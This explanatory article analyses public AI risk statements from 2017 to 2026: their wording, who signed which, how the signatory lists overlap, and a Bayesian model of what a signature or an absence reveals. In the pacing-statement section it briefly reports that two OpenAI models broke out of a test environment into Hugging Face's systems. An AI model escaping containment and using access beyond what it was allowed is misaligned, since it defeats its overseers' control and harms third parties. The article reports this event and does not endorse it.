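# What Selective Endorsement of AI Risk Statements Reveals About Expert Disagreement

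## What are the main AI risk statements, and what does each one say?

Since 2023, researchers and executives in the field have signed a series of short public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some are only warnings, others are demands for a particular policy, and one is closer to a political programme. News coverage tends to lead with the famous names and the number of signatures, so readers may treat each list as a rough measure of what experts believe.

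The lists of signatories differ, though, often because the same people signed one text but not another. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. According to the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the leaders of AI companies did not sign it, except for Elon Musk. Two months later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined Bengio and Russell in signing a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It seems unlikely that the three executives changed their minds about the danger in two months, but the texts were different. Signing some public statements on AI risk but not others is selective endorsement, and understanding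 it starts with what each text commits a signer to.

### Terms, and four things a signer may accept

The statements share a few terms. A frontier AI company develops the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are mentioned most often. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual or economic work that people do, though definitions vary by author. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) sets a high standard, defining AGI as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". (The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, was involved in four of the six statements below.) Superintelligence is still more capable AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

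Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. The worry is that each generation of AI could build the next one faster than people can. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. None of the six statements includes a p(doom), so the number of people who signed one doesn't show what p(doom) they hold.

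Someone who signs an AI risk statement may be accepting up to four things: a factual claim about risk (AI could cause this harm), a ranking of priorities (the harm deserves as much attention as some other problem), a forecast of timing (it could happen by a certain date), and a demand for action (somebody should do this about it). A person can easily accept some of these without accepting the others. For example, a researcher with a p(doom) of 2 percent may think that is high enough to make AI a global priority alongside pandemics, and also think that a six-month pause would achieve nothing.

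### The six texts

The oldest of these statements is the Asilomar AI Principles. They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Asilomar, California, on 5–8 January 2017, attended by more than a hundred researchers and other thinkers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The drafting was unusually careful for an open letter. Staff surveyed the attendees beforehand, had small groups debate the drafts on site, sometimes with several versions of one principle, and then polled everyone on each version. The final list contains 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

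Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover topics such as research funding, transparency, privacy and weapons. Only the last five deal with very advanced AI, and their wording is cautious. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". This leaves each signer to judge how much effort is needed, so even someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can agree. Principle 22 calls for strict controls on recursively self-improving systems. Principle 19 states that there is no consensus about how capable AI could become, and no principle contains a timeline. Anyone could sign, and after October 2025 there were 5,720 signers, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers.

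The pause letter commits a signer to far more. Institute staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The other signers learned of it only when someone asked them to sign. The letter became public in late March 2023, though its page is dated 22 March, and Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on the 29th. The institute then let anyone sign through a form, and in 2026 the total was 31,810.

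The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs cannot arrange this quickly, the signers want governments to impose a moratorium. They also want new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They warn that systems with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and raise questions about dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people. The letter gives no year for AGI, but it says existing systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. OpenAI had written that labs might "at some point" need outside review and slower growth, and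 the signers reply that the point is now. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though in the FAQs the institute suggested a threshold on the amount of computation in a training run.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy, released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy proposal or timeline. A signer accepts this ranking and the factual claim it implies, that the risk is large enough to belong there. In a preamble, the center says one aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the severe risks seriously, so that each of them knows the others do and knows that the others know it. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’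 Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at launch. The center publishes the names without a running total.

The Future of Life Institute returned to demanding a policy with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, this time in a single sentence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025. Signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The claims about risk and timing are in a context note above the statement, where the institute writes that leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade and that people's concerns range from economic obsolescence to extinction.

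The institute does not make clear whether signers accept the note as well as the sentence, and even the demand can be read in more than one way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release under a later date, quotes Russell's view that the demand is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety, however, called it a moratorium in its newsletter.

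Anyone can sign the statement. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and its website showed 134,015 at some point after March 2026. An undated count of 71,390 on the statement's own site includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaign group.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition including the institute announced on 4 March, repeats this prohibition almost word for word. It is one of 33 clauses under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Other clauses call for an off-switch for powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots before release, a bar on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Organisations and individuals can endorse the declaration only as a whole. The Project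 Liberty Institute qualified its endorsement with a comment that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. The Future of Life Institute hides the total number of signatures.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the pacing statement, was published on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign. The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and adds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It is more guarded about timing, saying only that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which people can sign without sharing that belief.

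The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The text does not call for a pause or slowdown now, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) stresses. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 on 2 August, the figure that the software developer Simon Willison recorded.

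| Statement | Claim about risk | Ranking of priorities | Forecast of timing | Demand for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles (January 2017) | AI may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Effort in proportion to expected impact | None | General duties of caution; strict controls on self-improving systems |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Profound risks, from propaganda to loss of control | Safety and governance ahead of larger models | No year for AGI, but the time for limits is now | Pause of at least six months beyond GPT-4; extensive regulation |
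| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Implied: the risk of extinction is large enough to rank | Alongside pandemics and nuclear war | None | None beyond making it a priority |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | In the context note only, up to extinction | None | In the context note only: companies aim for the coming decade | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support |
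| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | A race to replace people endangers jobs, liberty, democracy and family life | None among global problems; human control is "non-negotiable" | None | 33 clauses, including the prohibition on superintelligence |
| Pacing statement (July 2026) | Capabilities may outrun understanding and control | None | Companies believe automated AI research could be close | US support for tools that would make a later slowdown possible |

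Only the extinction statement ranks AI against other global dangers. The table's timing column contains less than the public argument about timelines would suggest, and none of the statements in the table includes a forecast in years in its signed text. A statement on AI and the economy, which is not in the table, does include one. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released it on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 economists and AI researchers as first signers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signers, according to Axios's *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

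The economists' statement opens with "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". It names one risk, large-scale job displacement, and also mentions large gains in living standards. It calls for research, incentives, guardrails and institutions. Because it doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, an economist with a negligible p(doom) could readily sign it. It therefore does not belong in the table, though it is a useful comparison with the six.

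### How the organisers gathered and checked signatures

For the pause letter, the institute approached prominent people before the launch and opened a form to everyone else. Somebody shared the embargoed letter on social media, and people "incorrectly and maliciously added" names to the list, in the institute's words, before it was ready to publish widely. By 31 March 2023, the institute had improved its process and gave an assurance that the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but this did not cover those further down.

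The Future of Life Institute says it now puts every published signature through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It labels signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their signature in public. These checks concern identity and don't test whether a signer knows anything about AI. The 134,015 signatures on the superintelligence statement are mostly evidence about the wider public.

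The Center for AI Safety vetted signers of the extinction statement more strictly. It confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and published only the names of people with sufficient professional standing. The center also sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes some people from computing, such as Altman and Martin Hellman, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

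Checks on the organisations supporting the Pro-Human AI Declaration look looser. The list includes both national unions, such as the American Federation of Teachers, and an organisation called Travel Lemming. Several organisations appear twice, so counting the entries would overstate the support.

Eligibility to sign the pacing statement depended on employment. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports 1,273 "verified signatories" on 30 July. Signers could withhold their names from the public. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, 867 of the 1,134 signers are named and 267 appear only as "Anonymous" with an employer. One OpenAI employee is listed there under his online pseudonym, roon. In a post reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,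 he says that he signed with his real name but the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

Employment at a frontier AI company is also a looser qualification than it may seem. The first-day list includes chief scientists and heads of safety teams, but also a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta, and each person counts once in the total.

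## Who signed which statements?

Arguments about what the statements mean tend to start from a few famous names, so the table shows whether each of fifteen people signed the pause letter, the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the pacing statement.

"Declined" applies only to people who have said publicly that they did not sign. "Not eligible" applies only to the pacing statement, which was closed to people outside the frontier AI companies. "Not found" means that the person's name is missing. They may have refused, never seen the text or never been asked. "Unconfirmed" appears only in the superintelligence column, where the evidence for some people is inconclusive.

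| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Pacing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | Not found | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Scott Aaronson, University of Texas | Not found | Signed | Unconfirmed | Not eligible |
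| Gary Marcus, New York University | Signed | Not found | Unconfirmed | Not eligible |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Declined | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Not found | Signed | Not found | Signed |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Signed | Not found | Not found | Not found |
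| Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | Not found | Signed | Unconfirmed | Not found |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | Not found | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Not found | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, newsletter writer | Declined | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |

The extinction column is the most reliable, because the Center for AI Safety checks its signers and displays hundreds of them by name. Mowshowitz's entry in that column is based on his own account. The pacing column is nearly as reliable. The first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list gives every public name, but about a quarter of the signers are anonymous, so someone who isn't named could still have signed.

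For the pause letter, the column relies on the first 237 entries in an early copy of the signatory list, posted on a blog as *List of Signatories in the Letter* (careersettler, 2023). The list puts prominent people first, and the Future of Life Institute vouched for this part of it after false names had appeared among the signatures. Outside sources confirm some of the column. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March 2023. LeCun said on Twitter the same month that he had not signed.

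The superintelligence column has the weakest evidence. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* lists the ten names at the top of the statement's front page, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, and quotes Kokotajlo saying that he signed. The evidence for the absences is a newsletter item that a library blog reposted as *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*. It reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta were missing, and that Gao, a current OpenAI employee, had signed. In the table, "leaders" includes LeCun, who was still Meta's chief AI scientist in October 2025. This interpretation is reasonable but could be wrong.

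### The profiles that recur

Bengio and Russell signed every warning that was open to them. Hinton signed all but the pause letter, which came out while he still worked for Google.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the same statements for three years. All three signed the extinction statement, which Time called the most unified statement yet from the heads of the leading companies, and none signed either of the two statements that asked for a halt. Amodei then signed the pacing statement, along with four other founders of Anthropic. Its public signatories do not include Altman or Hassabis, but they do include OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

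Those two gaps are weak evidence of opposition. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said, a day after publication, that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, commented on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

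None of the people running OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed the pause letter, but leaders of other AI companies did. Musk is listed as the chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. The other signatories include Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, the maker of a popular image generator, and Connor Leahy, the head of a smaller company called Conjecture. Both also signed the extinction statement two months later. The usual summary, that Musk was the only AI company leader to sign the pause letter, is therefore wrong. Whether people signed may have less to do with being an executive than with running one of the few companies that a pause would have stopped.

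Musk and Marcus did the opposite of the company heads, signing the pause letter but not the extinction statement. John Hopfield, a pioneer of neural networks, Peter Stone, who chaired a long-running study of AI's effects on society, and Rada Mihalcea, who directed the AI laboratory at the University of Michigan, are also on the early pause list but not among the names that the Center for AI Safety displays. These signatures complicate any ranking of the statements from mild to strong. If the extinction statement were simply a weaker version of the pause letter, everyone who signed the letter should have been comfortable signing the statement too. Some may have been, and never got round to it. But the pause letter raises propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and a person could worry about the first two without wanting to sign a sentence about extinction.

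According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles in 2017 even though he is sceptical of existential risk. He is the clearest case of someone who signed none of the four later statements. This pattern fits the cautious wording of the principles, which commits a sceptic to very little.

Employees sometimes sign statements that their company's leaders don't. When the pause letter had 1,125 signers, The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, counted three DeepMind researchers among them (Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar) and nobody from OpenAI. The three asked for a halt that would have covered their own company's work, though its chief executive had not called for one. All three and the chief executive later signed the extinction statement, and in 2026 Krakovna and Kenton, still at Google, signed the pacing statement. Gao, at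 OpenAI, signed the superintelligence statement, but no leader of the company did.

Two policy writers made less expected choices. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought was deeply flawed, but signed the next two statements. Dean Ball argued publicly against the superintelligence statement in October 2025 and then signed the pacing statement nine months later, when he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The lists of signatories show Ball supporting caution in 2026, but not that he had argued against an earlier call for it.

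### How far the lists overlap

Fifteen people chosen for their fame can't say how common any of these profiles is. Comparing whole lists gives a rough idea.

About 70 of the first 237 entries on the pause letter, or three in ten, also appear on the extinction statement. They include Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner, and many less famous professors. Signing both was therefore fairly common among established academics. The share for the whole pause letter must be far lower, because its early entries are mostly senior people, most later signers came through the open form, and the Center for AI Safety was more selective about the signatures it accepted.

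The overlap between the extinction statement and the pacing statement looks much smaller. At least 44 of the 867 people named on the first-day pacing list (about 5 percent) had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The overlap is larger near the top of the list, where nine of the first twenty people signed both, including Amodei, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

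The 5 percent figure doesn't show that the other 95 percent reject the extinction statement. Many of them would have been students or junior engineers in May 2023, or working on something else, and the center might not have listed them if they had tried to sign. Most people on the pacing list have no earlier signature to compare. This limits the evidence on selective endorsement, because few people's choices can be followed from 2023 to 2026.

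Counts like these also depend on how one matches names. Samuel R. Bowman, Joseph Carlsmith and Alexander Irpan signed the extinction statement under those names but the pacing statement as Sam, Joe and Alex, so a search for exact names misses all three. Employers are not much help as a check, because people change jobs. Schulman signed in 2023 from OpenAI and in 2026 from Thinking Machines. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic between the two statements, and Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, whom the center listed as Berkeley professors, signed the pacing statement from Meta and Google. There are also duplicates, such as Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, who appears twice on the early pause list.

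### Who signed the pacing statement

The pacing statement is the only list whose signatories all belong to a definable group. Of the 1,134 signatures in the first-day copy, captured on 28 July 2026, 76.5 percent are named and the rest are anonymous. The table shows the split by employer and the signing rates for that evening, which Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, posted and Mowshowitz reprinted.

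| Employer | Signatures in first-day copy | Share of signatures | Trask's count that evening | Employees according to LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
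| Total | 1,134 | 100% | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Almost half the signatures come from one company, and more than three quarters come from two. "Employees of frontier AI companies" describes the signers accurately, but a reader could easily picture a more even spread. The 18 others include people from Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, and one from EleutherAI, a research group that few people would call a frontier AI company. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

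Roughly a third of the Google signers withheld their names, compared with roughly a quarter at Anthropic and under a fifth at OpenAI. Google employees may have felt more exposed because Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported the statement, but this is a guess, since the list doesn't include signers' reasons for anonymity.

The signing rates seem more informative because they account for each company's size, but they depend on two numbers that are less certain than they appear.

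Trask got the numerators by searching the page for each company's name. This can count a person twice if the name appears twice in an entry, as it does for one signer whose job is at "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic". The error must be small, because the counts of people in the first-day copy are only 13 lower for Anthropic, 20 lower for OpenAI and 8 lower for Google, and part of that difference will be people who signed during the day. Dividing the lower counts by the same headcounts gives 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 percent, so nothing important changes.

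The headcounts are a bigger problem because LinkedIn counts people who say they work somewhere. It can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and it leaves out anyone without a profile. At companies that are hiring very quickly, the figure could be too high or too low, and the size of the error may differ between companies.

Only large errors in LinkedIn's employee counts would overturn the ranking. For Anthropic's rate to fall to OpenAI's 3.3 percent, Anthropic would need more than 16,000 employees, almost three times the LinkedIn figure. For OpenAI's rate to rise to Anthropic's, OpenAI would need to have only about 3,600 employees, a third of its LinkedIn figure. Errors that large seem unlikely. Whatever the exact numbers, Anthropic's employees were much more likely to sign than OpenAI's.

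The comparison between OpenAI and Google is less reliable. Trask labelled the third row "Google / DeepMind", but its headcount of 10,219 must be for DeepMind or something close to it, since Google as a whole employs many times that number. The 199 signers come from all over Google. One is a security officer at Google Cloud, and most entries give "Google" and no division, so nobody can tell from the list alone how many work at DeepMind. If a quarter of them work elsewhere in the company, DeepMind's own rate would be about 1.5 percent. But if LinkedIn overstates DeepMind's size and the true figure is nearer 6,000, and if nearly all the signers work there, the rate would match OpenAI's. Dividing by Google's whole workforce would give a small fraction of 1 percent, but that would count many people who have nothing to do with AI.

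A signing rate doesn't measure opinion by itself. The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. If they had better contacts at Anthropic than at Google, the companies' rates would differ even if their employees held identical views. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and adds that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names signed. The signing rate therefore varied a lot by rank.

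### How researchers study signatories in other fields

Comparing lists of signers is an established kind of research, including in mathematics. In December 2019, the American Mathematical Society's *Notices* published an essay in which one of the society's vice presidents criticised the diversity statements that many universities ask job applicants to write. Three public letters followed. Signers of Letter A defended diversity statements and stressed social justice, signers of Letter B asked for open discussion and took no position on diversity, and signers of Letter C called mandatory diversity statements "a mistake". *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (Topaz, Cart and colleagues, 2020) examines who signed each letter.

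The researchers first removed duplicates and obvious fakes from the lists, such as a Donald J. Trump of the "University of Washington, D.C." They then paid online workers to look up each signer's job, type of institution and field, and to infer gender and ethnicity from public information. Four workers researched each person separately. The researchers accepted an answer if at least three agreed, sent unclear cases out once more, and recorded no answer if there was still no agreement. Finally, they checked a random sample of 72 records by hand and found one possible error in ethnicity and four in professional role, only one of which affected the broader categories they used in the analysis.

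Letter A had 621 signers, B had 680 and C had 210. Six people signed both A and B, less than 1 percent of either list. Nobody signed both A and C. But 74 people signed both B and C, about 35 percent of C's signers and 11 percent of B's.

Letter B expressed no view on diversity statements, so a supporter of letter A could have signed it. Almost none did, while more than a third of the people who signed letter C, which opposed mandatory diversity statements, also signed B. These overlaps, unlike the totals, indicate that mathematicians saw the letters as belonging to two camps, regardless of their wording. The overlap between the pause letter and the extinction statement is more like that between B and C than that between A and B, since three in ten of the early pause signers signed both. The comparison is loose, because letters A, B and C were competing responses to one essay at the same time,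 while the AI statements came out over three years with different rules about who could sign.

Topaz and colleagues also found that the signers differed in gender, race and academic position. Of those who signed only letter A, the workers identified 50.7 percent as women. The people who signed only B were mostly white men in secure posts at research-intensive universities, and the 74 who signed both B and C were overwhelmingly so. The researchers connect this to theories about social power. Six of the ten disclose that they helped write letter A and signed it, so a reader may want to be more cautious about their interpretation than about their counts. The team published the data with the names, so anyone can check it.

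The 1,425 signers in the analysis are not a random sample of mathematicians or of any other group, as the researchers point out, so the results do not estimate what mathematicians think. The statistical tests treat these signers as the whole population, and a group called overrepresented on one letter is overrepresented relative to the other letters. Of the women in the data, 69 percent signed only letter A. This does not show that 69 percent of women in mathematics support letter A, because the data contain no women who signed nothing.

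The researchers would not even compare the totals. They knew that letter A opened for signing on 22 November 2019, but not when the other two opened, so B might have 59 more signatures than A because it was open a few days longer. This caution is even more important for the AI statements, some of which have been collecting signatures for years.

Trask's figures include an estimate of how many people could have signed, which the mathematicians' letters lack. That estimate lets us say that about 4 percent of the employees at three companies had signed the pacing statement by the first evening. Without one, nobody can work out a similar figure for "AI experts" and the extinction statement. Learning what the other 96 percent of employees thought would require knowing how many of them had seen the text before that evening, which a list of names can't show.

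## What can be inferred from a signature, or from its absence?

The 96 percent of employees whose names were missing from the pacing statement on its first evening presumably included some who opposed it, some who agreed but were wary of their managers, and some who hadn't heard of it. A simple model keeps these cases apart. A person signs only if the request reaches them, they accept the text well enough, and they expect the benefit of signing to exceed the personal cost. The probability of a signature is then a product:

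P(signs) = P(request arrives) × P(accepts the text, if it arrives) × P(benefit exceeds cost, if they accept it)

The same signing rate can result from very different levels of reach, agreement and willingness to sign. Suppose a statement reaches half of a company's employees, a tenth of those accept it, and four fifths of those who accept it think signing is worthwhile. The signing rate is 4 percent. It is also 4 percent if the statement reaches a tenth of the employees, four fifths of those accept it, and half of those sign. Most people who read the statement agree with it in the second company but not in the first, and this difference can't be inferred from the signing rate.

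### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a request to sign reached someone. Roose reported that the extinction statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed. A statement circulated this way will miss people without the right contacts, whatever they think about AI. The pause letter had an open form and heavy news coverage, so it probably reached most of the field within days. Still, outsiders can be sure a request reached a particular person only if that person signs or, like LeCun and Mowshowitz, says publicly that they declined.

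Acceptance is a matter of degree, because hardly anyone agrees with every word of a long letter. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that his organisation kept the extinction statement short so that people who disagreed about specific risks and remedies could still sign together. He said a list of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". A short text gives people fewer reasons to refuse, so a signature on it conveys less about their views. Outsiders can observe acceptance only when signers or refusers explain themselves, and most don't.

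The last condition compares the benefits of signing with the drawbacks, and both are hard to observe. The benefits vary a great deal between people, since one more name on a list of thousands achieves very little, while a famous name on a short list may make the news. The drawbacks vary even more, because a tenured professor and a junior engineer at OpenAI may hold the same view of a text and face quite different consequences for saying so.

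### A signature shows that someone passed a threshold

For beliefs about extinction, let *p* be a person's p(doom) and *t* the lowest p(doom) at which they would sign a particular text. They sign if *p* is at least *t*, so a signature shows that *p* is at least *t* but not how far above *t* it is.

For the extinction statement, *t* could be very low. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 percent might reason that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, more than Covid-19 caused, and conclude that AI belongs alongside pandemics as a global priority. Someone who puts it at 50 percent will reach the same conclusion, so both can sign sincerely even though one thinks extinction is fifty times as likely as the other does.

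A signature doesn't set even a firm lower limit, such as 1 percent, on the signer's p(doom), because the threshold *t* differs between people. A researcher who distrusts speculative estimates may want to see a 10 percent risk before calling anything a global priority, while another may think one in a thousand is enough. The threshold also depends on the personal downside of signing. Suppose, as a simplification, that the benefit a person sees in signing is *b* × *p*, proportional to how likely they think the catastrophe is, and that the downside for them is *c*. They sign when *b* × *p* exceeds *c*, so their threshold is *c*/*b*, and doubling *c* doubles it. Two colleagues with the same p(doom) of 5 percent can therefore make different choices because one of them has an employer who would be uneasy about the signature.

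A person may also sign a statement about a danger while rejecting the most dramatic version of it. Marcus signed a November 2026 statement that calls Anthropic unsafe. Two months earlier, he had dismissed extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), though he thinks AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks. A reader who inferred from his signature that he has a high p(doom) for the next few years would be badly wrong.

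Even a brief remark can be more informative than a signature. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That is still only a lower limit, but it specifies a probability and a time frame.

### An illustrative calculation

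Signatures still carry some information, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule works.

Suppose organisers ask 1,000 researchers to sign a statement. Half of the researchers are highly worried about AI, and 40 percent of that half sign, compared with 10 percent of the rest. This gives 200 worried signers and 50 unworried ones, so the probability that a given signer is highly worried is 80 percent. The 750 people who refuse include 300 worried ones, so knowing that someone refused lowers the probability that they are highly worried from 50 to 40 percent.

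The likelihood ratio gives the same answers. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation does not favor either side. The ratio is 40/10, or 4, for a signature and 60/90, or about 0.67, for a refusal, which is much closer to 1. Refusing is weak evidence here because most worried people refuse as well.

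Now suppose the organisers ask only 20 percent of each group, and an outsider sees only the final list. Of the 100 worried researchers asked, 40 sign, and of the 100 unworried ones, 10 sign. A signature still raises the probability that a researcher is worried from 50 percent to 80 percent. But 460 of the 950 people off the list are also worried, so an unexplained absence lowers that probability only to about 48 percent. Asking fewer people therefore makes an absence almost uninformative, but it doesn't change what can be inferred from a signature, as long as the organisers reach both groups equally.

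The table shows what happens to these probabilities when the assumptions change. Each row after the first alters one thing and keeps the rest.

| Invented assumptions | Highly worried, given a signature | Given a known refusal | Given an unexplained absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers ask 20% of each group; 40% of the worried and 10% of the unworried sign | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Organisers ask 40% of the worried but only 10% of the unworried | 94% | 73% | 46% |
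| Fear of employers halves both signing rates, to 20% and 5% | 80% | 46% | 49% |
| A commercial benefit raises the unworried signing rate to 30% | 57% | 46% | 49% |

If organisers mainly approach people they expect to be sympathetic, this selection effect makes being approached a sign of worry, which can outweigh the refusal. The second row shows that, under these assumptions, a person who turned the organisers down is more likely to be highly worried than a researcher picked at random, although a newspaper would probably take the refusal as a sign of less worry.

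In the third row, fear halves the signing rate in both groups. A signature is as informative as before, but silence is even less informative. The fourth row roughly describes the concern of AI executives' critics that unworried people have a reason of their own to sign. In that case, a signature raises the probability only from 50 to 57 percent, and it would not change the probability at all if the two groups signed at the same rate.

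Everything in the table depends on signing rates that are very hard to know for the real statements. Estimating them would take a survey that asked people how worried they are, whether anyone invited them to sign and whether they signed. The example also considers one researcher at a time, and combining the evidence from hundreds of signers is harder because they influence one another.

Still, the pause letter provides a rough check on the direction of the results. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei didn't sign it, but they later signed the extinction statement. Anyone who had taken their absence from the letter as evidence that they weren't worried about AI would have had to reverse that conclusion.

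### What signing costs, and what it pays

The most obvious risk of signing comes from one's employer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed the call for a prohibition, but no one in those companies' leadership had. Nine months later, hundreds of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the pacing statement, which both companies endorsed. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI employees who signed therefore had little reason to worry about contradicting the company's leadership.

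The whole increase should not be attributed to employers' approval, because all three of the model's conditions changed at once. The pacing statement makes a milder demand, its organisers aimed it at exactly these employees, and it came out just after the Hugging Face breach. Still, the increase at Anthropic, from six names to more than 500, is so large that it is hard to believe employers' approval played no part.

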